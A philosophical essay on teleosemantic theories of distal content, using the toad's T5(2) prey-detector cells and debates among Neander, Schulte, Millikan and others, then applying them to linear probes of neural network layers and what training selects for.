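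Heemskerk also considers limiting functions to effects that serve some need of the organism, which might help. A pigeon's wings make a whooshing sound, but the sound isn't one of their functions unless it does something for the pigeon, such as scaring off predators. This limit would exclude many irrelevant effects of the integrator. However, to see something clearly, a person needs the muscles to contract correctly, the eye to point in the right direction and the image to fall on the most sensitive part of the retina. All three serve the same need, so we can't use that need to decide which of them the integrator represents.

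## The toad's prey detector and selection for responding to distant things

An appeal to need does not settle what the integrator represents. Teleosemantic theories face a similar problem with perception, because an animal can respond to a distant object only by responding to nearer things. Philosophers have discussed this problem mainly using the example of toads and frogs, because neuroscientists know in some detail what makes these animals attack.

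### What T5(2) cells respond to

When an earthworm crawls into view, a toad turns towards it and snaps. This behaviour depends on T5(2) cells in the optic tectum, a part of the midbrain. In *Seeing Past Causes*, Collier (2018) summarises the neuroscientist Jörg-Peter Ewert's finding that these cells fire most strongly for a rectangle moving parallel to its long side, or for a moving square with sides no longer than 43% of the width of the animal's snout. A crawling worm fits the first description, and so does a strip of cardboard pulled lengthwise. The red earthworm *Eisenia foetida* also sets off the cells, although toads find it distasteful.

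This selectivity comes from a small circuit. Three types of cell, R2, R3 and R4, carry signals out of the retina. R2 and R3 drive T5(1) cells, which excite the T5(2) cells, while R3 and R4 drive TH3 cells, which inhibit the T5(2) cells. The balance between excitation and inhibition makes the T5(2) cells sensitive to worm-like shapes. Frogs have a very similar system, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that frogs with a damaged thalamus try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs, presumably because they have lost inhibition of this kind.

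Egan's *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science* explains why T5(2) firing is the most likely vehicle. The retinal cells' responses don't match the toad's behaviour, but T5(2) firing makes the toad turn towards its target without further processing. Matching the behaviour is a weak reason on its own, as with the nerves that drive speech, but the T5(2) cells, unlike the retinal cells, also distinguish worm-like things from other moving things. Each T5(2) cell covers one part of the visual field, so its firing also indicates where the target is.

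The dispute is therefore about content. Part of it is the vertical problem of whether the firing represents the worm as a worm, as food or as a small elongated thing moving lengthwise (a "worm-like thing" for short). But the firing might instead represent a worm-shaped pattern on the toad's retina, and not the object at all.

### Why selection leaves the distance open

Most teleosemanticists hold that a thing's function is whatever its ancestors did that led natural selection to favour things of that type. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is a function, because it kept our ancestors alive and the noise didn't. A diseased heart that can't pump still has that function. Penguins' flippers descend from wings but no longer have the function of flight, so some versions of the theory count only recent selection.

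This rule excludes useless side effects, but it leaves open which step of a useful process is the function. In an example from the philosopher Karen Neander, a change in the shape of antelopes' haemoglobin increased their uptake of oxygen. This let them move to higher ground, where they found richer summer pasture and so survived better. Each step helped the new haemoglobin to spread, so each could count as its function.

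Ancestral toads whose prey-detecting T5(2) cells fired when there was a worm ate better than their rivals. But the cells could respond to a worm only by responding to a worm-shaped pattern on the retina. Toads without this response would have missed the worms, so it contributed to the toads' success, unlike the noise a heart makes, which doesn't help it pump blood. As Balthazar reports in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, Neander accepts that when selection favours a system for doing one thing by doing another, it favours the system for doing both. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, cites a proof by Martínez that the animal would be equally fit whichever condition along the causal path it represented.

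### Neander's means and ends

Neander's solution is that the two responses are not on a par. The toad's visual system responds to retinal patterns as a means of responding to worms, but it doesn't respond to worms as a means of responding to retinal patterns. Her theory says that a perceptual state R represents C, and not a nearer cause P, if two conditions hold:

1. Selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C.
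2. If selection also favoured the system for producing R in response to P, this was because responding to P was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

The second condition removes the usual advantage of near causes. Mendelovici and Bourget, in their review *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, summarise it as a rule that only the most distal remaining candidate is represented.

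It is less obvious why the rule makes the worm the content, rather than food or nutrition, since toads respond to worm-like things in order to eat. Neander argues that nutrition doesn't meet the first condition. To respond to something is to be caused to act by it, and nutrition doesn't cause the toad to act, so selection can't have favoured a sensitivity to it.

She makes this more exact with a test for which of an event's properties is responsible for its effect. An event causes the firing because it has property D rather than property Q if it would still have caused the firing with D but without Q, and would not have caused it with Q but without D. The cells fire at cardboard that moves like a worm, though it isn't food, and don't fire at food that doesn't look like a moving worm. The worm therefore causes the firing because it is worm-like, not because it is nutritious.

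The first condition also excludes some causes further back than the worm. If rain brings earthworms to the surface, then rain is an earlier cause of the firing, and the toad responds to rain by responding to worms. But a worm that came up in dry weather would have fed the toad just as well, so responding to rain as such plausibly did nothing for the toad's ancestors.

| Candidate | Does it cause the cells to fire? | Did responding to it help toads? |
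|---|---|---|
| Worm-shaped retinal pattern | Yes | Yes, as a means of responding to the worm |
| Worm-like moving thing | Yes | Yes |
| Rain that brings up worms | Yes | No |
| Nutritional value | No | The cells never responded to it |

Neander's theory therefore identifies the worm as what the toad represents, but it implies that the toad represents it as a worm-like thing and not as food. A toad that snaps at cardboard is then not misperceiving it. But a damaged frog that snaps at something large and looming does misrepresent it, because selection didn't favour the system for responding to such things.

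Neander's test of causal properties compares two properties of the same thing, and it needs this restriction. If we used it to compare the worm with the retinal pattern, it would select the pattern, because projecting the pattern without a worm would set off the cells, while a worm in the dark would not set them off. Neander therefore needs one rule for choosing between the worm's properties and another for choosing between points on the causal path. Problems can arise when a property is also an earlier point on that path.

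### Insects that turn red

Schulte (2018) argues in *Perceiving the World Outside* that Neander's theory doesn't solve the distality problem. Garson describes one of Schulte's examples, in which an insect turns red whenever it eats potassium. Toads need potassium and have evolved to catch these insects only when the insects are red. What does the toad's state represent?

Neander wants perceptual states to represent visible properties such as redness, not hidden ones such as being rich in potassium. But here the potassium causes the redness, and through it the toad's response. Responding to potassium also helped the toad's ancestors. So the hidden property meets the first condition, and by the second condition it is a better candidate than redness, because the toad responds to redness as a means of responding to potassium. For real toads, being nutritious fails the first condition because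 it isn't what makes a worm long and thin.

Neander's asymmetry excludes the eardrum but can fail to exclude the button. Dretske had the reverse difficulty with the doorbell, because his asymmetry excluded the button but not the eardrum.

One could accept that the imaginary toad perceives potassium, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schulte thinks that Neander's rule arguably also gives the wrong contents in some actual cases, such as smell. Other critics, including Carolyn Price, doubt that the rule fits Neander's basic idea that a state represents whatever the system has the function of responding to. Schulte defends Neander on that point.

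### Constancy with two further conditions

Schulte keeps the idea that content depends on what the system has the function of responding to, but he replaces the rule about means and ends with a requirement that a constancy mechanism produce the perceptual state. In his example, an object one centimetre high makes an image of 2° on the toad's retina when it is far away and 32° when it is close. By geometry, those distances are about 29 and 1.7 centimetres. The T5(2) cells respond in the same way at both distances.

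No single retinal pattern is therefore present every time the cells fire normally, but a worm-like object is. Schulte counts something as a "normal cause" only if it is always present in normal situations, so each particular pattern drops out. He adds two further conditions:

- Naturalness: the state represents its most natural normal cause, which for Schulte means the least disjunctive one. This excludes "this retinal pattern or that one or any of the others".
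- Immediacy: if several normal causes are equally natural, the state represents the nearest. In the case of the red insects, the content is therefore redness and not potassium.

Immediacy has to come after constancy and naturalness. It favours near causes, so it would select something on the retina if the other two had not already excluded everything there.

Balthazar points out that having a constancy mechanism isn't enough. Suppose the toad's ancestors always met worms at the same distance and in the same light. Their visual systems could have coped with other conditions but never had to. The same retinal pattern would then have been present on every occasion that mattered for selection, so it would be as much a normal cause as the worm. Balthazar regards this as a minor objection, since Schulte can require that the mechanism dealt with varied stimulation during selection.

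### Garson's three objections

Garson's first objection is that Schulte gives no reason for relying on constancy alone, even though Dretske's 1986 solution is more general. He compares Schulte to someone who claims that knowledge requires justified true belief but gives reasons that support only true belief. Even if a more general theory is better, other things being equal, the greater generality of Dretske's solution doesn't show that Schulte's theory gives any perceptual state the wrong content.

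Second, Garson calls the naturalness condition ad hoc. He agrees that it gives the right answer but thinks it doesn't follow from any deeper principle about content. This seems to be his most serious objection, because Schulte's preference for distant things over long lists of near ones rests entirely on the naturalness condition.

His third objection is that the red insects have nothing to do with the distality problem. Redness and potassium are both properties of the insect, so everyone already agrees that the toad's state is about the insect. All that remains is the vertical problem of which property the state represents.

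This is a fair description of the example, but we can change the example. Suppose the insects turn red when a snake is near, and toads have evolved to flee from red insects because this saved them from snakes. The toad then responds to the snake by responding to the insect. Neander's rule implies that the toad's state is about the snake, while Schulte's immediacy condition favours the insect. The insect and the snake are different objects at different points on the causal path, so a theory of distal content does need a way to choose between them.

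Schulte (2022) replies in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* that Garson's criticisms fail. He also thinks the Dretskean alternative isn't viable, because it faces an empirical problem and a problem about response functions that change. The second problem seems similar to Ryder's doubt that a state's function stays the same as an animal learns.

### A constant feature of the light

Balthazar's main objection starts from how constancy mechanisms work. A visual system has access to a surface's colour only through the light it receives, whose intensity depends on both the surface and the illumination. To respond the same way to the same surface in different illumination, the system has to detect something in the light that stays the same.

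He illustrates this with two adjacent surfaces that fill the field of view. The white one reflects all the light that falls on it, and the grey one reflects half. A simple visual system treats the region that sends it the most light as white. Psychologists once proposed such a mechanism for human vision.

| Illumination | Light from the white surface | Light from the grey surface | Which surface looks white |
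|---|---|---|---|
| Bright and even (6 units on each) | 6 | 3 | The white one |
| Dim and even (3 units on each) | 3 | 1.5 | The white one |
| Uneven (3 on the white, 9 on the grey) | 3 | 4.5 | The grey one |

The amount of light from the white surface halves between the first row and the second, so no particular amount is always present. But in both rows the white surface sends more light than the grey one. "Being the brightest region" is a property of the light reaching the eye, and it is present every time the system correctly registers white, so it is a normal cause by Schulte's standard. In the third row the system goes wrong, and its response follows the light rather than the surface.

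Real vision uses more complicated features of the light, but Balthazar expects the same argument to apply to them, and it may well apply to the toad too. To register an object's height, the toad's visual system presumably has to combine the size of the image with some cue to distance. Multiplying the angle by the distance gives about 57 for the distant object and 56 for the close one. If the toad's nervous system computes anything like this product, the result stays nearly constant while the retinal image varies, and it is closer than the worm to the toad's response in the causal chain.

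Schulte could reply that the colour of a surface is more natural than a comparison between regions of light. Balthazar first answers that comparisons and other relations are not always less natural. For example, distance is a relation between two places, and philosophers often treat it as a clear example of a natural property.

His second answer comes from the chemistry of colour. An electron in a surface absorbs light only if the light's energy matches the gap between the electron's current energy level and a free higher one. If the free levels are 2.2 and 3.0 electron volts higher, the surface absorbs light of about those energies and reflects the rest. So the property that produces colour is a relation between energies, much like the relation between brighter and darker regions.

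One could instead identify the colour with the surface's overall disposition to reflect certain proportions of light, which doesn't seem to be a relation. But this disposition has very different physical bases in different surfaces, such as electrons, vibrating molecules, or structures about as small as a wavelength of light. Balthazar argues that this makes the disposition look disjunctive, which Schulte's condition was supposed to avoid.

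The chemistry is less persuasive than the example of the two surfaces. Many different mixtures of light can make a region the brightest, so if having varied physical causes makes a property unnatural, the property of the light is unnatural too. The chemistry therefore shows at most that the surface and the feature of the light are equally natural. But that is enough to defeat Schulte's view, because his immediacy condition then selects the nearer of the two, which is the feature of the light.

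### Conditions for the toad's success

Ruth Millikan's theory, often called consumer-based, explains content by what happens after the firing. In her terms, one part of an animal produces a representation and another part, the consumer, uses it. The representation's content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to do its job in the way that led selection to preserve the consumer.

Millikan's standard example is the beaver, which splashes its tail on the water to warn other beavers, who then dive for cover. In the past, diving helped them when there was danger and wasted energy when there wasn't, so the splash means danger. In the toad, the visual system is the producer and the system that controls snapping is the consumer. Snapping has fed toads when there was food in front of them, so the prey detector's firing means that food is there. The firing doesn't have to be a reliable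 sign of food, as long as it coincided with food often enough for toads to benefit.

This excludes the retinal pattern, because the pattern doesn't provide the toad with food. Artiga makes the same point about dragonflies, whose target-detecting neurons guide them to a catch in 95% of cases. He adds that the light on the retina does, in one sense, help explain why the animal ate, since the neurons wouldn't have fired without it. But to find the content, we have to take the firing as given and ask what else the consumer needed.

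The chain of noisy stages shows how much this changes. It now runs from a worm through early visual activity to the T5(2) cells. When the cells fire, the toad always snaps, and it eats if there is a worm, which happens 82% of the time. That figure rises to 90% if the early activity was also present and falls to 10% if it wasn't. But once we know whether there is a worm, the early activity makes no difference, because when the toad snaps, it always eats if there is a worm and never eats if there isn't.

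In Roche and Sober's analysis of what makes a state occur, the near cause screens off the distant one, but the worm screens off the near cause when we ask what makes the behaviour succeed. This gives a principled reason to prefer distant contents without a rule against disjunctions, because a disjunction of every possible retinal pattern does no more to feed the toad than a single pattern does. Later events, such as food reaching the stomach, also screen off the worm, but they are results of the snap rather than conditions for it.

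Millikan's theory has more trouble choosing among properties of the prey itself. Artiga argues that it doesn't determine which property the state represents, since being nutritious, being small and not being poisonous all helped the consumer to succeed. Success can also depend on other conditions, since an infected fly may make a frog ill and a nearby crow may eat the frog. Neander objects that, on Millikan's theory, the frog's state would then mean something like "uninfected food with no crow nearby".

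Millikan replies that the producer must also have the function of making states that correspond to the content. A frog's eyes receive no information about infections or crows in such cases, so its visual system can't have the function of making states that correspond to them. This restriction is sensible, but it means the consumer's needs alone no longer determine the content.

Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu is an extreme case for Millikan's theory. The kimu are imaginary colour-blind animals. A mutation gives some of them an internal state that red things cause and that they enjoy. Every morning they climb a hill to see something red, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection favours the mutation only for this reason. On Millikan's theory, the state means that a place is free of snorf, although the kimu may never have seen a snorf and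 would walk up to a crowd of them to see a red flag. On Neander's theory, it means red.

Millikan accepts this result. She argues that a state can represent a property that doesn't cause it, because otherwise a tortoise could hardly represent food. Price adds that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. But this is a reason for selection to favour the climbing, and it is harder to see it as the kimu's own reason. Their behaviour around the red flag is strong evidence that they aren't tracking snorf.

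Neander and Schulte also object that the contents Millikan assigns don't fit the science of vision. Vision scientists usually assume that an animal must represent an object's visible surface before it can represent anything deeper, such as whether the object is edible. On Millikan's theory, a simple animal may represent only the deeper property.

### Cause or covariation

Collier thinks we don't have to choose whether the toad's detector represents a worm-like thing or prey. On Neander's causal version of informational teleosemantics, a state represents whatever it has the function of being caused by. On the covariation version, which Collier defends, it represents whatever it has the function of covarying with. On this version, a state carries information about prey if it changes the probability of prey, much as Shea requires. A barometer carries information about a coming storm in this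 way, although the storm doesn't move the needle, because falling air pressure causes both the storm and the needle's movement.

Toads waste energy if their cells trigger snaps too often when no prey is present, so selection favours cells whose firing coincides with prey often enough. If a catch provides ten times the energy a snap uses, snapping gains the toad energy on average whenever more than one firing in ten coincides with prey. Collier adds that selection doesn't simply favour the cells that carry the most information, because gathering information also takes resources.

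On the covariation theory, T5(2) firing means both "worm-like thing" and "prey". Neander regards this double content as a fault, but Collier thinks "worm-like thing" explains how the circuit processes what the toad sees, and "prey" explains why snapping makes sense. When a toad snaps at a distasteful red earthworm, its state correctly represents the worm-like shape but misrepresents the earthworm as prey.

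Egan agrees with Neander that the content "worm-like moving thing" fits the research better than "prey" does. It describes what the T5(2) cells respond to, whereas "prey" fits their responses only loosely. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Todd Ganson objects to Neander's causal theory on the grounds that animals sometimes judge distance from visual cues that are statistically related to it but not causally connected to it. If so, the resulting states can represent distance on the covariation theory but not on Neander's.

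The choice between the two versions also affects where Neander's rule about means and ends stops. The covariation definition needs a further rule to exclude retinal patterns, since the cells covary with those too. Adding Neander's rule excludes the retinal pattern in favour of the worm-like thing. But the cells covary with worm-like things as a means of covarying with prey, so the rule then excludes the worm-like thing as well. Next it would exclude prey in favour of nutrition, which also covaries with the firing. Neander's rule stops at the worm-like thing only because she requires the content to be a cause of the firing.

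### Whether the science needs selected functions

Neander argues that cognitive science supports her theory, because cognitive scientists already use the notion of a normal function when they explain how brains process information. Egan disagrees. To explain how toads detect prey, researchers had to find the cells responsible and work out exactly what makes them fire. Neither task required them to know why the cells evolved. They had to learn what the cells respond to before they could say what selection favoured the cells for, and Egan thinks their explanation was essentially complete once they had learned this.

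Egan also denies that selection is needed to explain mistakes. Suppose a researcher describes a device as adding numbers. If it receives 57 and 43 and gives 99, it has made a mistake, whatever its history, because 99 isn't the sum. She thinks even calling T5(2) firing a representation of a worm-like thing is a convenient way to summarise what the cells respond to, and that one could say everything important in causal terms.

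Egan seems right about the order of discovery, but her account of mistakes is less convincing for an animal than for an adding machine. A frog that snaps at its own limbs after brain damage is bad at detecting worm-like things, but it may be very good at detecting anything that moves. To say that it has gone wrong, we need a reason to describe it as a detector of worm-like things. Egan's reason would be that this description explains how healthy frogs succeed in catching prey. That reason depends on treating a catch as a success, though not on evolutionary history.

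Her causal description also doesn't settle how distant the represented thing is. The T5(2) cells respond both to worm-like objects and to the retinal patterns those objects produce, and a complete account of the circuit includes both. Researchers give the worm a special place in the explanation only because they want to know how a toad catches its prey.

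## A trained classifier read layer by layer

The engineers who train an image classifier know exactly what its training rewarded, whereas biologists have to work out what selection rewarded in ancestral toads. The engineers can also record all of the classifier's internal states. This makes the classifier a good case for asking which layer best represents the target, and how much the answer depends on a layer's closeness to the output.

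To test a layer, a researcher runs labelled pictures through the trained network, keeping its weights fixed, and records the layer's activations. She then trains a linear probe to predict the labels from those activations. For each possible label, the probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, and the softmax function turns the sums into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts the probe's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. She then measures how often the probe's most probable label is correct on pictures that weren't used to train the probe.

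In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared linear probes to thermometers placed at many points in a system. Training a linear probe can't get stuck in a false optimum, so a poor score usually reflects the layer rather than an unlucky run. The score measures linear separability, or how well flat boundaries can divide the activations for one label from those for the others.

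### The layer curves of 2016

The networks Alain and Bengio probed included ResNet-50, which sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. It processes each picture in 16 successive blocks.

| Where the probe reads | Share of pictures it gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Input pixels | 99% |
| After block 3 | 88% |
| After block 7 | 76% |
| After block 13 | 51% |
| After block 16 | 31% |

The error rose only once between blocks, from 76% to 77% after block 8. A second image classifier, Inception v3, showed the same steady improvement.

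Part of the slope comes from how the researchers took the measurements. The complete early layers were too large to probe, so for ResNet-50 they averaged each feature over the whole picture. This left the probe 256 numbers after the first block and 2,048 after the last. On the raw pixels, the same step would leave only three, the average amounts of red, green and blue. The early probes therefore had fewer numbers to use and no information about where anything was in the picture. For Inception v3, the researchers gave every probe 1,000 features picked at random, but some points in the network had about 4,000 features and others had hundreds of thousands. They concluded that there was no simple fair solution.

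Depth alone doesn't guarantee a good score. In another experiment, Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network to recognise handwritten digits and added a connection that bypassed the first half. The connection made the network trainable, but their probes of the bypassed layers showed no useful signal.

### Why a later layer can score higher

The data processing inequality implies that no complete layer carries more information about the label than the pixels do, and Alain and Bengio noticed that this appears to conflict with their curves. Whether a photograph contains a lion is at most one bit of information, and any network that finds the lion gets that bit from the pixels. But a person reading a printout of the file's raw code would not quickly spot the lion. A network's later layers, like the later visual areas of the brain, hold the information in a more usable form.

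Usable information, which Yilun Xu and colleagues defined in 2020, makes this exact. We first choose a family of readers, such as all linear probes. The usable information about a label Y in a layer L is then

H(Y) − the lowest average loss that any reader in the family achieves when predicting Y from L.

H(Y), the entropy of the label, is the loss of a reader that predicts from label frequencies alone. If the family includes every possible reader, the result is ordinary mutual information. A smaller family can't give a higher result, but its result can increase from layer to layer.

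The hallway light is a small example. It is on when exactly one of two switches is up, and the first layer of its network just records the positions of the two switches.

| | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with the light | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Information usable by a linear probe | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Best accuracy of a linear probe | 75% | 100% |

A probe can be right 75% of the time with no usable information, for example by predicting "on" unless both switches are down. A linear probe is more confident the further its weighted sum is from the threshold. Here the sum is highest when both switches are up, which is the one case the probe gets wrong. No choice of weights gives a lower average loss than giving "on" a probability of 50% every time.

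A reader with one hidden layer of its own could recover the full bit from the first layer, much as someone with the key can read an encrypted file (an example from Baker and colleagues).

The same effect appears in a real network, a vision transformer probed in *Layer by layer, module by module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, 2026). A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and processes them as a language model processes tokens. Each of its blocks includes a step that expands the activations to four times their usual width, followed by a fixed function that changes each number separately. The function can't add information, and the probes before and after it have the same number of weights. But on small photographs with speckle noise, the best probe score in any block was 59.9% before the function and 63.4% after it. In the block that reached 63.4%, the function must have made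 information about the picture easier for a linear probe to read.

On the clean version of the collection, the function had the opposite effect. The best probe before the function scored 92.3%, and the best probe after it scored 85.3%. A single step can therefore make a layer more usable for one task and less usable for another.

### When the last layer isn't the best

The 2016 probes predicted the same labels the networks had been trained to predict. Engineers also use a network's activations as a general-purpose embedding, a list of numbers that describes a text or picture and serves as input for other tasks. The last layer is often a poor choice for this purpose.

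*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer of several language models on 32 tasks, such as identifying the emotion in a message and grouping scientific papers by subject. The models included Pythia, Llama 3, Mamba and BERT. On nearly every task, some middle layer did better than the last one, and the average advantage ranged from 2% to 16%. The best layer was often about halfway through the network.

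Skean and colleagues found a different pattern in vision. Four image models (ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE) improved up to the last layer on ImageNet, while a fifth, AIM, peaked in the middle. AIM is autoregressive: it learns by predicting the next piece of its input, as most language models do. They concluded that autoregressive training causes the peak in the middle. But this can't be the whole explanation, because BERT, which learns by filling in missing words, also did better in its middle layers.

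They also report that prompt entropy, a measure of how evenly a text's token vectors spread over different directions, falls in the middle layers of Pythia. A network can squeeze the vectors into a few directions and spread them out again without losing any information, so the fall doesn't mean that the network loses information there and recovers it later. The inequality rules out such a recovery for complete layers.

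Odonnat and colleagues dispute the explanation based on autoregression. They point out that the training data of the image models in question included ImageNet, so the pictures were familiar. They tested their own vision transformer, which isn't autoregressive, on 11 other image datasets. Without further training, its last layers did worse the more the new pictures seemed to differ from its training data. After further training on each dataset, the last layer did best. They suggest that layers become more specialised the closer they are to the final classifier.

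This comparison changes two things at once, though. Further training makes the new pictures familiar, but it also trains the last layer to predict the same labels that the probe is tested on. The last layer may then do well only because it is close to those labels.

A larger study helps separate the two explanations. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained more than 144,000 probes on vision and language models. In one test, they trained probes on clean photographs and tested them on blurred or noisy versions with the same labels. As the images got worse, the probes worked best at earlier layers. Unfamiliar images therefore seem to affect which layer works best even when the labels don't change. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) similarly reports that middle layers generally did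 better than the last layer on six sets of shifted data.

In the larger study, choosing the best place also helped more on harder datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.87. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Odonnat and colleagues measure difficulty by the error of the probe on the last layer's output. On a set of flower photographs where that probe already scored 99.6%, no other place could gain more than 0.4 points. But room for improvement doesn't explain why the best place moved earlier.

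They found that "last layer" is too coarse a description. In the 15 vision models, the best place to read was most often inside the last block, just after the fixed function described above, rather than at the block's output. In the language models, reading at a single fixed place 60% of the way through gave 86% of the average gain from searching for the best place.

Middle layers also do well when the target is human brain activity. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review of comparisons between language models and brain recordings, describes a study of four models in which the match with brain activity never peaked in the final layer, either before or after further training.

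These results suggest that the last layer has an advantage mainly when the researcher scores it against what the network was trained to produce. A language model's last layer has to predict the next word, which requires different information from grouping papers by subject. Landau and Keren ask whether it makes sense to assess what a model represents without specifying a task, and it doesn't seem to, at least when the question is which layer is best.

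### What a rising curve leaves out

Alain and Bengio explain that training directly optimizes the last layer to make the labels linearly separable. Any separability in earlier layers is a by-product. A high score at the last layer therefore shows that training worked, but not whether the layer represents the animal, the annotators' label or just the word the network is about to produce.

Suppose half the photographs show dogs and half show foxes, and a fifth of each were taken at dusk. The annotators label every fox photographed at dusk as "dog", and the network learns to reproduce their labels perfectly. A middle layer has one unit that fires for foxes and another that fires at dusk. The last hidden layer has a single unit, which fires when the label is "fox".

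| Accuracy of a linear probe | Middle layer | Last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| For the training label | 100% | 100% |
| For the animal | 100% | 90% |

The layers score the same against the labels, and a little noise in the middle layer would make the last layer look better. The last layer no longer distinguishes foxes at dusk from dogs, but a researcher would see this only by scoring the layers against the actual animals.

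A high probe score in a middle layer needs equally careful interpretation. Baker and colleagues give the example of a network trained only to sort objects into categories. A linear probe can read an object's pose (the direction it faces) from the middle layers but not from the input or the output, even though the task doesn't require the network to report pose. The information may help with an intermediate step or be left over from one, and the probe's accuracy is the same either way.

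### Baselines and control tasks

Researchers compare a probe's score with various baselines. Each one removes a different part of the score.

| Comparison | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the commonest label | Success that comes from unequal numbers of each label |
| The same probe on an untrained copy of the network | Success that the pictures and the network's design make possible without training |
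| The same probe on a control task with random labels | Success that comes from the probe's own ability to memorise |
| Labels the network wasn't trained to predict | Much of the advantage of being close to the training loss |
| Pictures whose label and animal differ | Success with the animal that comes only from tracking the label |

When Alain and Bengio probed a small digit-recognition network before training, the probes' error still fell from 8% near the input to 2% at later layers. No label had influenced the network yet, so the later layers' closeness to the loss can't explain this drop. Most of the improvement came from the first step that set negative numbers to zero. Random features can be useful for classification, and without this baseline, a researcher might credit the improvement to training.

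John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure how much a probe learns by itself. For a probe that reads parts of speech from a language model, the control task gives each word a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears. The language model can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose a large probe scores 96% on parts of speech and 91% on the random tags, while a linear probe scores 93% and 63%. The large probe is more accurate, but its selectivity is 5 points, compared with 30 for the linear probe. The linear probe's accuracy is therefore better evidence about the language model.

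Selectivity doesn't remove proximity bias and can make it worse. Suppose a classifier has learned to distinguish dogs from foxes, and the control task assigns each breed of dog and each species of fox one of two random labels, divided evenly within each group. A middle layer that still distinguishes the breeds and species could let a probe score 100% on both tasks, for a selectivity of zero. A last layer that distinguishes only dogs from foxes would let it score 100% on the real task and 50% on the control, for a selectivity of 50 points. The last layer has higher selectivity because training has removed the details needed for the control task.

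Testing with random labels also can't reveal whether a probe computes the answer by following a rule. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) discusses Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could tell whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a powerful enough probe could recover the list of moves from the activations, learn the rules and work out the board. The untrained copy of the network is a better check here, because such a probe could often recover the moves from its activations too. Interventions, which a later section covers, test whether the network uses what the probe finds.

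Large networks also need baselines because they allow more chance matches. Landau and Keren describe a 2026 paper in which Gröger and colleagues prove that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and target properties grows with model size. When Gröger's team corrected for this, much of the apparent similarity between different large models disappeared. Layers can also differ in width, as they do in ResNet-50, so a fair comparison needs a separate baseline for each layer.

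### What gradient descent selects for

These baselines concern what a probe can read from a layer. On teleosemantic theories, what the layer represents also depends on its function, which in a classifier would have to come from training or design. Training works by gradient descent. The network processes some examples, and an algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.

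Gradient descent differs somewhat from natural selection because it repeatedly adjusts a single network rather than favouring some members of a population over others. Goldstein and Levinstein nevertheless argue that training counts as the selective process teleosemantics requires, and Shea's theory already allows functions to come from learning. Training changes the weights, while an activation lasts only as long as the network is processing one input. The activation presumably gets its function from the weights that produce it, much as the firing of the toad's neurons gets its function from the circuit that evolved.

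A network's layer curve doesn't depend on this history. If an engineer chose weights at random and they happened to match those of a trained classifier, the probes would give the same scores. Landau and Keren discuss a similar case from the philosopher Donald Davidson: Swampman, a perfect copy of a person created by accident when lightning strikes. On Shea's theory, Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but they can acquire it once he starts learning from successes and failures. By the same reasoning, the randomly weighted network would at first represent nothing definite, even if the probes scored well.

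If training does create functions, a state that fires for dogs might have the function of tracking the animal, tracking the label or keeping the loss low. The last answer is the least helpful, because every useful state in the network helps to lower the loss, just as every useful organ helps an animal to survive. Lowering the loss therefore can't explain why one state means "dog" and another means "fox".

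The choice between the label and the animal depends on the theory. Millikan's theory picks out the condition that made a state's use succeed, which was the worm in the toad's case but is the label here. If the network answers "dog", the loss is low when the label is "dog", whatever animal is in the photograph. The label screens off the animal, much as the worm screened off the nearer causes.

Neander's theory seems to support the animal as the content, because it requires the content to be a cause of the state. Earlier labels shaped the weights, but the label on a given photograph doesn't cause the network's response to it, because the network computes its response from the picture alone and the algorithm compares it with the label afterwards. Still, when annotators make systematic mistakes, the content may not be the animal even on this theory. Training on the photographs above rewards the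 same response to a dog and to a fox at dusk, so the property it selects for may be "looks like what the annotators call a dog".

If annotators instead mislabel one photograph in ten at random, nothing in the picture predicts which ones, so a network can't learn a general rule for copying the errors. Tracking the animal itself is then the best way to lower the loss on new pictures. The case that training selected for tracking the label gets stronger as the annotators' errors become more systematic.

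The engineers who run gradient descent could also help determine what a network represents. They collect labels because they want a network that recognises animals. If they test the finished network on animals whose species they know and discard it when it calls foxes dogs, then tracking the animal helps to explain why the surviving network exists. This is a reasonable case for the animal as the content, but it relies on the engineers' choices and not on the training loss. A network could also have one function from training and another from its designers, and the two would conflict for every fox at dusk.

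Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, is more cautious about hidden layers. He distinguishes a functional sense of representation, in which these networks trivially have representations, from a relational sense, in which parts of a model correspond to parts of its target. The input and output layers represent in the relational sense because people interpret their values as features of the target. But he sees no good reason, in general, to believe that individual hidden units or layers stand for particular aspects of the target. A probe's success doesn't directly resolve this doubt, because the probe uses a weighted sum of many units, with weights learned separately from the network, and that sum may not match any division the network makes.

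Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that training puts no direct pressure on a language model to represent the world or the truth. The first stage of training rewards predicting text, and later stages reward answers that people rate highly. A model might still come to represent the world because this helps it do these things well, and they think there is good evidence that models do. *The Vector Grounding Problem* gives more weight to the later stages. It argues that some language models, particularly those trained on human feedback, have the causal and historical connections to the world that give their internal states meaning, even if those models have never processed an image.

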